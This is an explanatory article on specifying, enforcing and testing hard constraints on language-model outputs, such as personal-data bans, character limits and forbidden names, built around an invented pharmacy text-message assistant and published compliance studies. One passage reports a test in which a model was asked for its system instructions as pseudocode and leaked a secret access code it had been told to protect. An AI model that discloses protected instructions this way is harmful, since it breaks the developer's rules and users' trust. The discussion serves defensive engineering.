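# Hard constraints on language-model outputs: specifying, enforcing and testing rules on personal data, length and forbidden names

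## What a hard constraint is and where it can be enforced

A language model is a program that takes in a passage of text and produces words that are likely to follow. Developers build these models into products that summarise documents, answer customers or fill in records, and they often set rules for the output. A hard constraint is a rule for which a single violation makes the whole output fail, however good the rest of it is. "The summary must have at most 280 characters" is a hard constraint, so a summary of 281 characters fails. "Keep the summary brief and friendly" is a soft preference, because an answer can partly meet it despite a stiff sentence, and readers can disagree about how well it does. A violation is an output that breaks the rule as written in the developer's specification.

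Four kinds of hard constraint are common. The first excludes personal data, often called personally identifiable information (PII), which is information that identifies a person or can be linked to one, such as a name with an address or a phone number. The second limits length in characters, words or list items. The third forbids particular names or words, such as a competitor's brand or an unannounced product. The fourth requires a format, most commonly JSON, a notation of labelled fields that other programs can read. One missing bracket can make the whole JSON output unreadable to those programs.

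A rule can be hard without being easy to check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a paper on scoring model answers during training, uses "hard" only for rules that a program can verify on the surface of the text: word, sentence and paragraph counts, formats, and bans on certain punctuation. It excludes qualities such as "concise" or "professional" and anything that requires understanding the meaning. This definition suits automatic scoring but is too narrow for a deployed product. A ban on personal data allows no exceptions, yet counting characters does not show whether a sentence identifies someone.

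### Why developers need such rules

*We Need Structured Output* (Liu et al., 2024) surveyed 51 people at one large technology company in autumn 2023, more than half of them software engineers, and collected 134 cases in which they wanted to constrain a model's output. Format constraints were the most common, with 26.1% of cases calling for a standard or custom template and 16.4% for valid JSON. Another 16.4% limited length, and 8.2% excluded specific terms, items or actions, including personal data.

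Most of the respondents wanted the output to match format and exclusion rules exactly, but accepted an approximate match for length. Some described strict length limits, however, because whether a length rule is hard depends on where the text will go. Text that overflows its box on the screen is usually thrown away, and a YouTube Shorts title can't exceed 100 characters.

Their reasons were mostly practical. Other software had to read the output, screens and platforms had fixed limits, and leaked personal data would damage users' trust. Without guarantees, respondents requested several answers and checked them until they found a valid one, or wrote custom code to clean up the output.

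*From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) analysed 2,163 prompt templates (reusable instructions with slots for the user's input) from open-source applications rather than a single company, and found stated constraints in 35.7% of them. Of those constraints, 46.0% were exclusions and 10.5% were word counts. The 46.0% figure overstates the demand for rules that forbid names, because most of the exclusions the paper describes target invented answers, unnecessary commentary or technical errors such as the wrong type of database query.

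*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) pairs 2,087 prompt templates that developers had shared publicly with 12,623 testable output criteria, about six per template. OpenAI's GPT-4o derived the criteria from the templates, and the researchers verified a sample. The developers themselves might have listed different criteria, but the count suggests that a typical application has to satisfy several rules at once.

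Reliability was still the main worry in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners who build agents, which are systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Among those with a system in production or on trial, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. About 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data, so the model often already had information that it could disclose in breach of privacy.

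### How a model produces text

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far as input and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software picks "all", the model computes new probabilities for the token after "So long and thanks for all", and gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

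The model receives an instruction as additional text in its input. Developers put standing rules in the system prompt, which the software places before the user's message, and the model computes its probabilities from both. Most current models have also gone through instruction-tuning, extra training on instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes them much more likely to produce text that follows the instruction. The instruction changes the probability of each next token without changing the model's parameters, and a forbidden token ordinarily keeps a probability above zero.

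Small odds add up over a long answer. If a forbidden name is a single token with probability *q* at each step, and an answer has *n* steps, the chance that the name appears at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the chance *q* of producing the forbidden name at each step is one in ten thousand, and an answer has *n* = 300 steps, the name will appear in about 3% of answers, or about 300 in every 10,000. An instruction that cuts *q* to a tenth of that lowers the number to about 30. Real probabilities vary widely from step to step, since the name is very unlikely at most steps and quite likely at the few where it would fit.

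The trouble arises at those few steps, and always picking the most probable token does not remove it. Manning's *How do we constrain the behavior of LLMs?*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, describes a chatbot told never to mention dolphins. A user asks it about football in Miami, where the team is the Miami Dolphins. The question makes the forbidden word the natural continuation, and if that word is still the most probable token despite the instruction, a system that always picks the most probable token will produce it every time.

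An instruction can make a model much more likely to meet a constraint, as a small experiment by Mao and colleagues shows. They took fifteen filled-in prompt templates that required JSON and added a sentence forbidding any other text. The share of outputs containing only JSON rose from 40% to 100% for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o. Fifteen outputs are too few to show that a model always complies, because one that failed one time in ten would still get all fifteen right about a fifth of the time. A later section covers how often prompted models fail in larger tests.

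### Four places to enforce a rule

The Manning chapter counts four points at which one can intervene in a model's behaviour: the training data, the training of the base model, fine-tuning, and code that handles the output. A developer who builds on somebody else's finished model has no access to its original data or training, but does control the prompt and sometimes the way the software picks tokens. For such a developer the places are these:

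- **The prompt.** The developer states the rule in the system prompt, which makes violations less likely.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training of the finished model, from examples, preferences or rewards, changes its parameters so that compliant text becomes more probable from the start.
- **The choice of tokens.** In constrained decoding, software removes forbidden tokens from the model's choices at each step, so that they cannot appear.
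- **The finished text.** An output check, also called downstream checking, examines the text before or while it reaches the user, and the system can then block, repair or regenerate an output that fails.

Prompts and fine-tuning can make a violation less likely but can't rule it out, because they only change the probabilities of the model's outputs. Constrained decoding and output checks can enforce a rule regardless of those probabilities, but errors in their code can still let violations through.

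Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, put this difference on a scale. They call a constraint "prompt-only" if the program states it to the model but never checks it, "code-checked" if the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one, and "capability-bound" if the program gives the model no means of violating it, for example by never offering it a certain tool. A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the model makes a mistake or text planted in its input steers it away from the rule, while a code-checked one fails only if the check has a bug.

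They applied the scale to 5,017 constraints in 40 popular open-source agent systems. Code enforced 78% of them, but 67% of the constraints that shape the request were prompt-only. Across all the systems, 268 prompt-only constraints concerned only form, which code can always check. For example, TradingAgents, a financial system, asks its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names. It then checks only that the reply contains a tool call, although a line or two of code could also check the number and names of the indicators.

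Code that checks a model call can still miss constraints that the task requires. In 82% of the places where these systems call a model, code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of the places met every required constraint. Language-model agents derived the list of required constraints without seeing the code, and human reviewers corrected it. STORM, a system that writes long articles, asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." on whether a topic is appropriate. Its code checks only whether the reply starts with a capitalised "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case.

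The companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed rely heavily on the prompt. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without fine-tuning, and teams complained that fine-tuning takes much effort and has to be redone when the underlying model changes. When the survey asked practitioners how they evaluate outputs, 74% named human review, 52% a second language model and 42% rule-based checks. Only 31 people answered that question, so the percentages are rough. *AURA* (2026), which describes a system that diagnoses faults in recommendation software, reports that the hardest lesson from running it was the need for a defensive layer at every point where output leaves the model.

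### The two errors of a checker

A checker is any program or model that tests whether an output breaks a rule. It may be a few lines of code that count characters, or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to judge whether the output complies. Either can miss a violation or raise a false alarm on an output that complies.

Three rates describe how often this happens. Recall is the share of violations that the checker catches. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant outputs that the checker flags. The following invented counts cover 10,000 outputs, of which 100 break the rule.

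| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant output | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is only 90 out of 288, about 31%, so more than two alarms in three are false. Precision is low because compliant outputs outnumber violations by 99 to 1, and even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. If a better prompt cut the violations to 10 in 10,000 and the checker stayed the same, it would catch 9 of them and raise roughly 200 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 4%. A developer therefore needs to know all three figures and roughly how common violations are. For a hard constraint, the most serious errors in the table are the 10 missed violations, because each one breaks the rule in front of a user.

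A checker can avoid missing forbidden outputs by blocking everything, or avoid false alarms by passing everything. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a checker can avoid both errors if and only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether any given text breaks it. A ban on listed phrasings is decidable because a program can search for them. Rules about whether an output is true, or what code will do when run, are undecidable in their general form. For these rules, every checker that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

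The theorem concerns the number of possible texts and sets no minimum on the average error, so a checker for an undecidable rule may still work well in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues conclude from it that a rule defined by meaning or effect is better written as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. There is no reason to accept any error when a rule concerns only the characters in the text. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of model judges, accordingly recommends an exact string search for questions such as whether an output mentions "Project X", and reserves the judges for tone and style. Personal data is harder to classify because a program can recognise the pattern of a phone number, but whether a first name and a job title identify somebody may depend on records unavailable to the checker.

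## Writing a rule that a program can check

The worked example from here on is an invented pharmacy that uses a language model to answer customers' text messages. Its developer has set three hard constraints: each reply must have at most 300 characters, must give no personal data except the current customer's order number, and must never name Marlow Health, a rival chain that is also invented.

Two programmers could turn the same three rules into different code. One might count an emoji as one character and the other as two. One might check only the message to the customer, while the other also checks the model's query to the order database. They might disagree about whether a pharmacist's work number is personal data when the pharmacy's own website lists it. The developer therefore has to decide first what unit to count, which text each rule covers, what exceptions it has, which instruction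 gives way in a conflict, and what happens to an output that fails.

### What to count

The sentence "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" has 41 characters including spaces, 9 words and, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, 11 tokens.

Tokens are a poor unit for measuring text that people read, even though developers can use them to cap a model's output. The same text can have different token counts in different models, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned developers that the model splits the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous version did. At roughly four characters per token, 75 tokens hold about 300 characters, but after an increase of that size they might hold only about 220. A model's hidden reasoning also counts towards its output, so a cap on output tokens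 limits the reasoning and the visible reply together.

The term "word" also needs a definition. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of length instructions, counts anything between spaces or line breaks as a word. By that definition, "twenty-four" is one word, and so is the lone hash sign that marks a heading in Markdown, a simple formatting notation.

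Characters suit the pharmacy best because phone networks measure text messages in characters, but the number that fits depends on the encoding. According to *How long can a message be?*, a guide from the business messaging company Twilio, one text message holds 160 characters from a basic set of 128 called GSM-7. The network splits a longer message into segments of 153 characters, so a reply of 300 fits into two. A single emoji or curly quotation mark switches the whole message to another encoding, with only 67 characters per segment. The same reply then takes five segments, and Twilio charges for each. The pharmacy's software therefore replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones and removes emoji before it counts.

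### Which text the rule covers

The message to the customer may be only part of what the model writes. Many models write out their reasoning first, and a model with tools also writes tool calls, which are requests to other software such as an order database. A rule that covers all of this text could stop the assistant from working. For example, the model may have to put the customer's phone number into a tool call to look up an order.

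The pharmacy applies all three rules to the outgoing text message only. This is safe as long as the assistant's one tool reads the pharmacy's own database and customers never see the assistant's reasoning. If the developer later adds a tool that emails a courier, personal data could leave through the tool call, and the personal-data rule would have to cover the text of that call too.

Commercial filters also have limits. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells filters for text going into and out of a model. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, these filters do not examine the model's reasoning. The personal data filter also ignores tool calls and tool results. AWS warns that if a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the filter does not mask the address.

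A prompt alone is unlikely to make a model follow a rule in its reasoning. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 questions, each with one instruction, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a requirement to use JSON. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer and 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning. No model ever wrote its reasoning in JSON. Newer models may do better, but the gap is large enough to justify measuring compliance separately for answers and reasoning.

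Another question of scope is whether the rule covers quotations. If a customer asks "Is Marlow Health cheaper?", a reply that begins "You asked whether Marlow Health is cheaper" names the rival, though only in repeating the customer's words. The pharmacy counts this as a violation because the name still appears in its message. The rule doesn't cover the customer's own message, since a filter that blocked incoming messages naming the rival would leave those customers without an answer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes separate settings for incoming and outgoing messages.

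### Exceptions, conflicts and failures

A program can check an exception only if it has the information to recognise it. Suppose the pharmacy's order numbers consist of "PH-" and six digits. A program can recognise that pattern, but other customers' order numbers have the same pattern. The program therefore needs the current customer's record, so that it can allow that customer's numbers and reject all others.

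The pharmacist's work number raises a similar problem. A direct line identifies one person, so it is personal data even if the website lists it. The pharmacy's only exception is for order numbers, so the assistant may not send the direct line. It may send the branch's general number, which identifies nobody. A developer who wanted to allow published work numbers could give the checker a list of them. Without one, the exception "unless the number is public" would not be checkable, because the program could not determine which numbers are public.

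The pharmacy's three rules can't conflict with one another, since a short, neutral reply always satisfies all of them. They can conflict with what the customer wants, such as a full explanation of a medicine, or with other instructions, such as a requirement to include a 340-character safety warning. The developer has to decide in advance which takes priority. Here the 300-character limit does, so the assistant asks the customer to phone the branch instead of sending part of a warning.

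Stating the priority in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will respect it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a test in which the system prompt contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user then asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. In its reasoning, the model noted that the response must not contain the code, but it then included the code in the pseudocode. Searching the response for the exact code would have caught the error.

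The specification must also state what happens after a violation. The AWS filters can block a text and send a set message instead, or mask the offending part with a label. Masking can make a reply longer ("[NAME]" has more characters than "Ann"), so the software should check the length afterwards. The pharmacy blocks every reply that fails and, if it has nothing better to send, uses a fixed text: "Sorry, I can't answer that by text. Please call your branch." That text must also satisfy the three rules.

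### The three rules in full

With these decisions made, the developer can replace each vague wish with a rule that two programmers would implement in the same way.

| Rule | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Keep replies short enough for a text message. | After the software has replaced curly quotation marks and removed emoji, the outgoing message has at most 300 characters, including spaces, line breaks and links. |
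| Personal data | Respect people's privacy. | The outgoing message contains no individual's name, home address, email address, phone number, date of birth, medicine or order number. The only exception is an order number in the current customer's record. |
| Forbidden name | Don't talk about competitors. | The outgoing message does not contain "Marlow Health" in any mix of capital and small letters, with or without a space or hyphen between the words. Quotations count. "Marlow" alone is allowed. |

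Hard cases show whether the wording is clear enough. In the table below, the current customer lives at 14 Marlow Road, and the pharmacy has a branch in the same street.

| Text in the reply | Personal data rule | Forbidden name rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Order PH-204913 is ready." (the customer's own order) | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Order PH-204931 is ready." (someone else's order) | Violation | Allowed |
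| "We will deliver to 14 Marlow Road." | Violation | Allowed |
| "Our branch is at 2 Marlow Road." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Call our pharmacist, Priya Shah, on 01632 960147." (a published direct line) | Violation | Allowed |
| "Call the branch on 01632 960100." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "You asked whether Marlow Health is cheaper." | Allowed | Violation |

A program can't just search for "Marlow" or for anything that looks like an address. The first address is the customer's home and the second is a shop, and a program can distinguish them only by checking the pharmacy's records. A later section on methods for matching names covers the reverse problem, in which an unrelated clinic's name contains "Marlow Health".

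A checkable rule can also leave out part of what the developer wanted. The personal data rule lists seven kinds of information, so the reply "The head teacher of the village school has already collected hers" passes, although many local people would know who that is. The developer could add "or anything else that identifies a person", but a program would then have to judge what readers might know. One solution is to have code enforce the list as a hard constraint, and have a model judge or a person look for the remaining cases.

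### How developers write rules in practice

Developers' own prompts are a good source of checkable rules, as *PROMPTEVALS*, a dataset of prompt templates and criteria, shows. Vir and colleagues took the templates from a May 2024 snapshot of the LangChain Prompt Hub, a public collection. One template asks for up to five highlights from a financial table, in a professional tone. "The response lists no more than five highlights" is a good criterion for it, because the limit is in the prompt and a program can count the highlights. The researchers reject "the highlights should be specific" because it is vague and hard to measure, and they reject correct spelling because it would apply equally to any task. However, they accept the professional tone, so a criterion they consider good may still need a model to judge it.

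Of the criteria, 2,393 concerned the structure of the output, 679 its length and 384 the exclusion of particular terms. People wrote these criteria into shared templates, which might not include a company's private rules on names or personal data.

The dataset also shows that a language model can draft criteria but tends to miss some on its first attempt. Reviewers correcting GPT-4o's first lists for a sample of 20 templates added 1.35 criteria per list and removed 1.1. The researchers then had GPT-4o make two more passes, one to add rules stated in the prompt and one to delete criteria that were wrong, redundant or hard to check. In a sample of 200 of the resulting lists, reviewers added fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2. For a hard constraint, a developer should still compare the list with the original requirements, because a checker tests only the rules on the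 list.

Vir and colleagues also fine-tuned two small open models on the dataset to write such lists in one pass. These models scored about 0.82 for similarity in meaning to the reference lists, where 1 is a perfect match, and GPT-4o scored 0.68. The comparison favours the small models, because they had trained on lists made in the same way as the reference lists. It shows that a small model can imitate the three-pass process, but gives little evidence of whether developers would prefer its criteria.

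Some tools let developers write the rule directly as code. LMQL's *Constraints*, a chapter in the manual of a programming language for prompts, describes conditions on the length of a text, on the choice from a fixed set of answers, and on the pattern of its characters. Developers can join conditions with "and" and "or". The pharmacy's length rule would look like this:

`"[REPLY]" where len(REPLY) < 301`

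LMQL enforces the condition by constrained decoding and stops early if it can't steer the model to a valid text.

The manual's examples show that a reply can satisfy a condition and still be useless. One prompt asks for four different greetings in fewer than ten tokens, and the output breaks off during the first: "1. Hello there It's nice". A length rule may therefore need a second rule requiring the text to end with a complete sentence.

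The other two pharmacy rules are harder to express. The chapter lists no condition for "must not contain", so the developer would have to build one to exclude the rival's name. A pattern can force an order number into the right form, but it can't show whose order it is.

AWS similarly uses different kinds of filter for forbidden names and personal data. For names, AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an exact-match list of up to 10,000 entries, each of up to three words, so "Marlow Health" would fit. For personal data, AWS uses a machine-learning model that estimates from context whether text is sensitive. Developers set up both filters in the same product, but only the word list gives a predictable result for every text.

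### Wording the rule for the model

The specification defines what the checker tests, and the prompt has to get the model to comply, so the two don't need the same wording. Copying the whole specification into the prompt can do harm.

Leaving a rule out of the prompt is risky. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and tested how often models met each one with and without it in the prompt. Omitting a requirement lowered the success rate by 22.6% on average. The models still met 41.1% of unstated requirements almost every time, especially those about format. They did much worse on requirements that apply only in certain situations, as the pharmacy's rule on order numbers does.

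Good behaviour that the prompt doesn't ask for can also disappear when the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. But accuracy fell by as much as 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt. A reasonable compromise for the pharmacy is to state the three hard rules briefly in the prompt and keep the definitions and the table of hard cases for the checker.

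The wording of a rule matters too. Zhan and colleagues built a test called WISE that varies only the phrasing of the rule. It has 100 short questions, each with a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered every question three times per phrasing, and the same program counted the words. The main results cover eleven models and exclude two Gemini models whose recorded answers were very short whatever the target.

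| Instruction (N is the target) | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

All six instructions set the same limit, but the success rate of the last is about 20 percentage points below that of the plain "Answer using exactly N words". In a second round, "Use no word count except N" did even worse, at 18.7%. Misleading language can't fully explain the losses. Five people all read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as asking for exactly N words, yet the models' success rate was 12.2 points lower with it.

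Negative wording is only part of the explanation. In a comparison, nine models followed the plain instruction 54.9% of the time and a longer positive version 48.2% of the time. They followed a positive sentence with the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", only 36.7% of the time, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" version. The wordings that cause failures also differ between models. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" barely affected Claude Opus 4.8, but "Use no word count except N" lowered its success rate from 80.7% to 24.0%.

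Wording mattered less when the limit allowed a range of lengths. For answers of 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89.4% of the time with a positive instruction and 80.6% with an "avoid" version. The effect was larger when the answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once, with compliance at 77.4% for the positive wording and 44.3% for "avoid". Most of the additional failures were answers that omitted the keyword.

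For JSON the order was reversed, with 13.1% of answers complying under the positive wording and 20.6% under "avoid". Nearly all of that gain came from GPT-4o mini, whose compliance rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, so the result is weak evidence that "avoid" suits format rules in general. It does show that a developer can't assume one style of instruction works best for every rule and model.

These experiments used English questions with very short answers, and none tested a character limit or a banned name. For the pharmacy, they support the modest recommendation that the developer start with a short, positive instruction that gives the number early, such as "Use at most 300 characters", then try several equivalent wordings on the model that will answer customers. The checker must stay the same so that any difference comes from the wording. The developer should repeat the comparison after changing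 models. For Claude Opus 4.7, for example, Anthropic advised developers to adjust existing prompts because the model took literally some instructions that earlier models had interpreted loosely or skipped.

A positive version of the third rule might be "Call any other pharmacy 'another pharmacy'". This gives the model something to write instead and keeps the rival's name out of the prompt, since including the name can make the model more likely to use it. The checker still searches every outgoing message for "Marlow Health", whichever wording the prompt uses.

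## How reliably models obey a rule given only in the prompt

A prompt that bans a word fails most often when the word is the natural answer. The Miami Dolphins example in the first section showed why to expect this, and later experiments have measured how often it happens.

### One forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model received each prompt both plain and with an added ban, such as 'Do not use the word "Paris" anywhere in your answer'. Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt with a ban, 40,000 in all, and used a program to search them for the forbidden word.

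The study calls the pull towards the forbidden word semantic pressure and writes it as P0. This is the probability that the model's answer starts with the word when the prompt contains no ban. It adds up the different ways of writing the word ("Paris", "paris", "PARIS") and leaves out longer words such as "Parisian". The chance of a violation once the ban is in place follows the formula

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0),

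where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a word with P0 = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.67 and the formula gives about 6%. For a word with P0 = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the result is about 39%. The measured rates rise in the same way.

| P0 (probability without the ban) | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
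|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

The formula describes these group averages well, but prompts with the same P0 differ widely. A developer could use it to judge which kinds of question are risky, but not to predict the answer to a single question.

Rana also measured P1, the probability of the forbidden word with the ban in the prompt, so P0 − P1 is how much the ban lowers that probability. Among prompts with P0 of at least 0.8, the average reduction was 0.90 where the model's most likely answer complied and only 0.19 where it didn't. Part of this gap is there by definition, since a prompt counts as a failure only if the word stays likely. But the two groups had almost the same P0, so a developer couldn't have used it to predict which prompts would fail.

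The prompts where the model obeys the ban and those where it doesn't also look alike through most of the network. The model has 28 successive layers, and the forbidden word becomes likely only in the last six. In those layers, the ban suppresses the word in the first group but mostly fails to in the second. Rana tested this by copying internal values from the run without the ban into the run with it. Copying them at the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38 in prompts where the model had obeyed, which undid much of the suppression. Copying them at any of the first 18 layers changed almost nothing.

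### Whether naming the word makes things worse

A ban on a word has to mention it, which might make the model more likely to use it. Rana found that the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably but not enough, and in the remaining third it changed little. Increases in probability were typical of failures at low pressure, where the model would hardly have used the word if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

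Rana also found that attending more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" does not explain the model's failures, although this is a popular explanation. The model did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in nine open models in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, named after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to. Each of about 5,000 prompts contained a topic, the instruction "do not mention X", and then up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The researchers then measured the probability of X. They found that X became more likely after the ban, an effect called rebound. It was strongest when the filler was about the same topic and weakest when the filler repeated earlier text. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed little or no rebound.

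Mann and colleagues' evidence is weaker than Rana's. Their main comparison is with the probability of X after the longest fillers, when the ban is still in the prompt but far back. Some of the rebound may therefore come from the recent mention of X, regardless of whether "do not" came before it. They also measured probabilities rather than finished answers, and several of their models, such as GPT-2 Small, are old and were never trained to follow instructions.

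Together, the two studies give some support to the previous section's advice to keep the rival's name out of the pharmacy's prompt. Rana suggests banning a category instead ("Do not mention any cities") but didn't test whether that works better. It could help only where the model fails because the rule names the forbidden word. A category ban can't keep the name out of the model's input when a customer asks "Is Marlow Health cheaper?"

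### How far these results carry over

One small open model does not represent current frontier models. Rana's task is also unusually hard, because the prompt demands a single word and forbids the correct one, so the model can comply only by giving a worse answer. In most real replies, the model can word its answer differently.

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested a task that gives the model more freedom in its wording, the party game Taboo. The model has to describe a word in at most 30 words without using a list of forbidden ones, which are the words most people would use. They used 194 Italian cards and also forbade words with the same root. Google's small Gemma 3 4B complied with the rules on 34.0% of cards when the prompt left out the ban and on 91.2% when it included it.

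The other model, GPT-OSS-20B, complied on 97.4% of cards when it could reason before answering and on 72.2% when the researchers switched reasoning off. With reasoning on, its only violations were related forms of forbidden words, which a program checking for exact matches would have missed.

Reasoning doesn't help every model, however. The BAAI FlagEval team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly. Claude Sonnet 4 and the DeepSeek models followed checkable instructions less well when they reasoned, and more of the reasoning models had trouble over several turns of conversation.

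For the pharmacy, the chance of naming Marlow Health will vary greatly with the question. "Is my order ready?" has nothing to do with rivals, so P0 is close to zero. P0 is higher for "Where else could I get this today?" or a direct question about Marlow Health. If only one customer in a hundred asks such a question, a test on ordinary messages could show almost no violations even if the model often named Marlow Health when answering those questions.

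### Several rules at once

The pharmacy's reply also has to satisfy two other rules. The joint pass rate is the share of outputs that satisfy all their constraints at once, and for a set of hard constraints it is the figure that counts. If each of three rules holds in 97% of replies and the failures are independent, the joint pass rate is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.913, or 91.3%.

If failures were independent, about 870 of 10,000 replies would break at least one rule. If failures tended to occur in the same replies, the joint pass rate would be higher, up to 97% if they always coincided. If they never coincided, it would be 91%, so independence is close to the worst case. To reach a joint pass rate of 99% with independent failures, each rule would have to hold in about 99.7% of replies.

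*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures how the share of answers that obey every rule falls as rules are added. Its Constraint Saturation Evaluation draws on 36 types of rule, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a forbidden word, a required word, a ban on digits or a valid table. Software added 1 to 12 of these rules to a writing task and discarded combinations that no text could satisfy. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, and only code checked the answers, which kept a model judge's mistakes out of the scores.

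Averaged over all models, the share of individual rules that a reply satisfied when it had *k* rules to follow was close to

72.0% × 0.922<sup>*k* − 1</sup>.

Each added rule thus lowered every rule's average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula on prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the results for prompts with nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

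The joint pass rate fell much faster. With eight rules, the models satisfied about 41% of the individual rules, but only 5.7% of replies satisfied all eight. Failures of different rules in the same reply were nearly independent. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences broke two rules at once. Vasileva found no sign that particular rules interfere with each other, so a developer can't fix the problem by choosing compatible rules.

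Multiplying pass rates averaged across models can greatly underestimate how often a reply satisfies every rule. Eight factors of 41% give less than 0.1%, while the measured rate is 5.7%. The average mixes very different models, and the strong ones produce most of the replies that satisfy everything. A developer should multiply rates only for the model and rules that will be used, and check the resulting estimate against the measured joint pass rate.

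The next table shows how much the models differed. The last column gives the number of rules at which fewer than half of a model's replies satisfied every rule.

| Model | Rules satisfied, 1 rule | 3 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Joint pass rate below 50% from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 84.8% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 rules |
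| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 71.7% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 45.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 54.6% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 rules |

Twelve of the fifteen models dropped below 50% with three rules or fewer. A model's score with one rule was a poor predictor of its score with more. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with one rule but eleventh with eight. The test includes none of the newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series, which may well manage more rules at once.

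The type of rule mattered as much as the number of rules. Models avoided a forbidden word in 98% of replies when that was the only rule, and in 87% when there were eight or more. No other rule held up as well. Compliance with an exact number of paragraphs was 100% when that was the only rule, but averaged 40% over all the prompts that included it. In general, compliance fell most for rules that require the model to keep track of something throughout the text. These results suggest that models will obey the pharmacy's ban on a name more reliably than its character limit, which the next section covers.

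The 98% figure also gives context for Rana's 44% failure rate, because a one-word answer, unlike an essay, usually leaves no other way to make the same point.

### Failures that come from the set-up

Some of the failures reflect the settings more than the models' ability to follow rules. Because reasoning counts towards the output budget, a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its budget went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. With only the budget increased, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% at five rules instead of three. Asking the models to plan first did not consistently help, while retries and self-correction, which a later section covers, let them follow one or two more rules.

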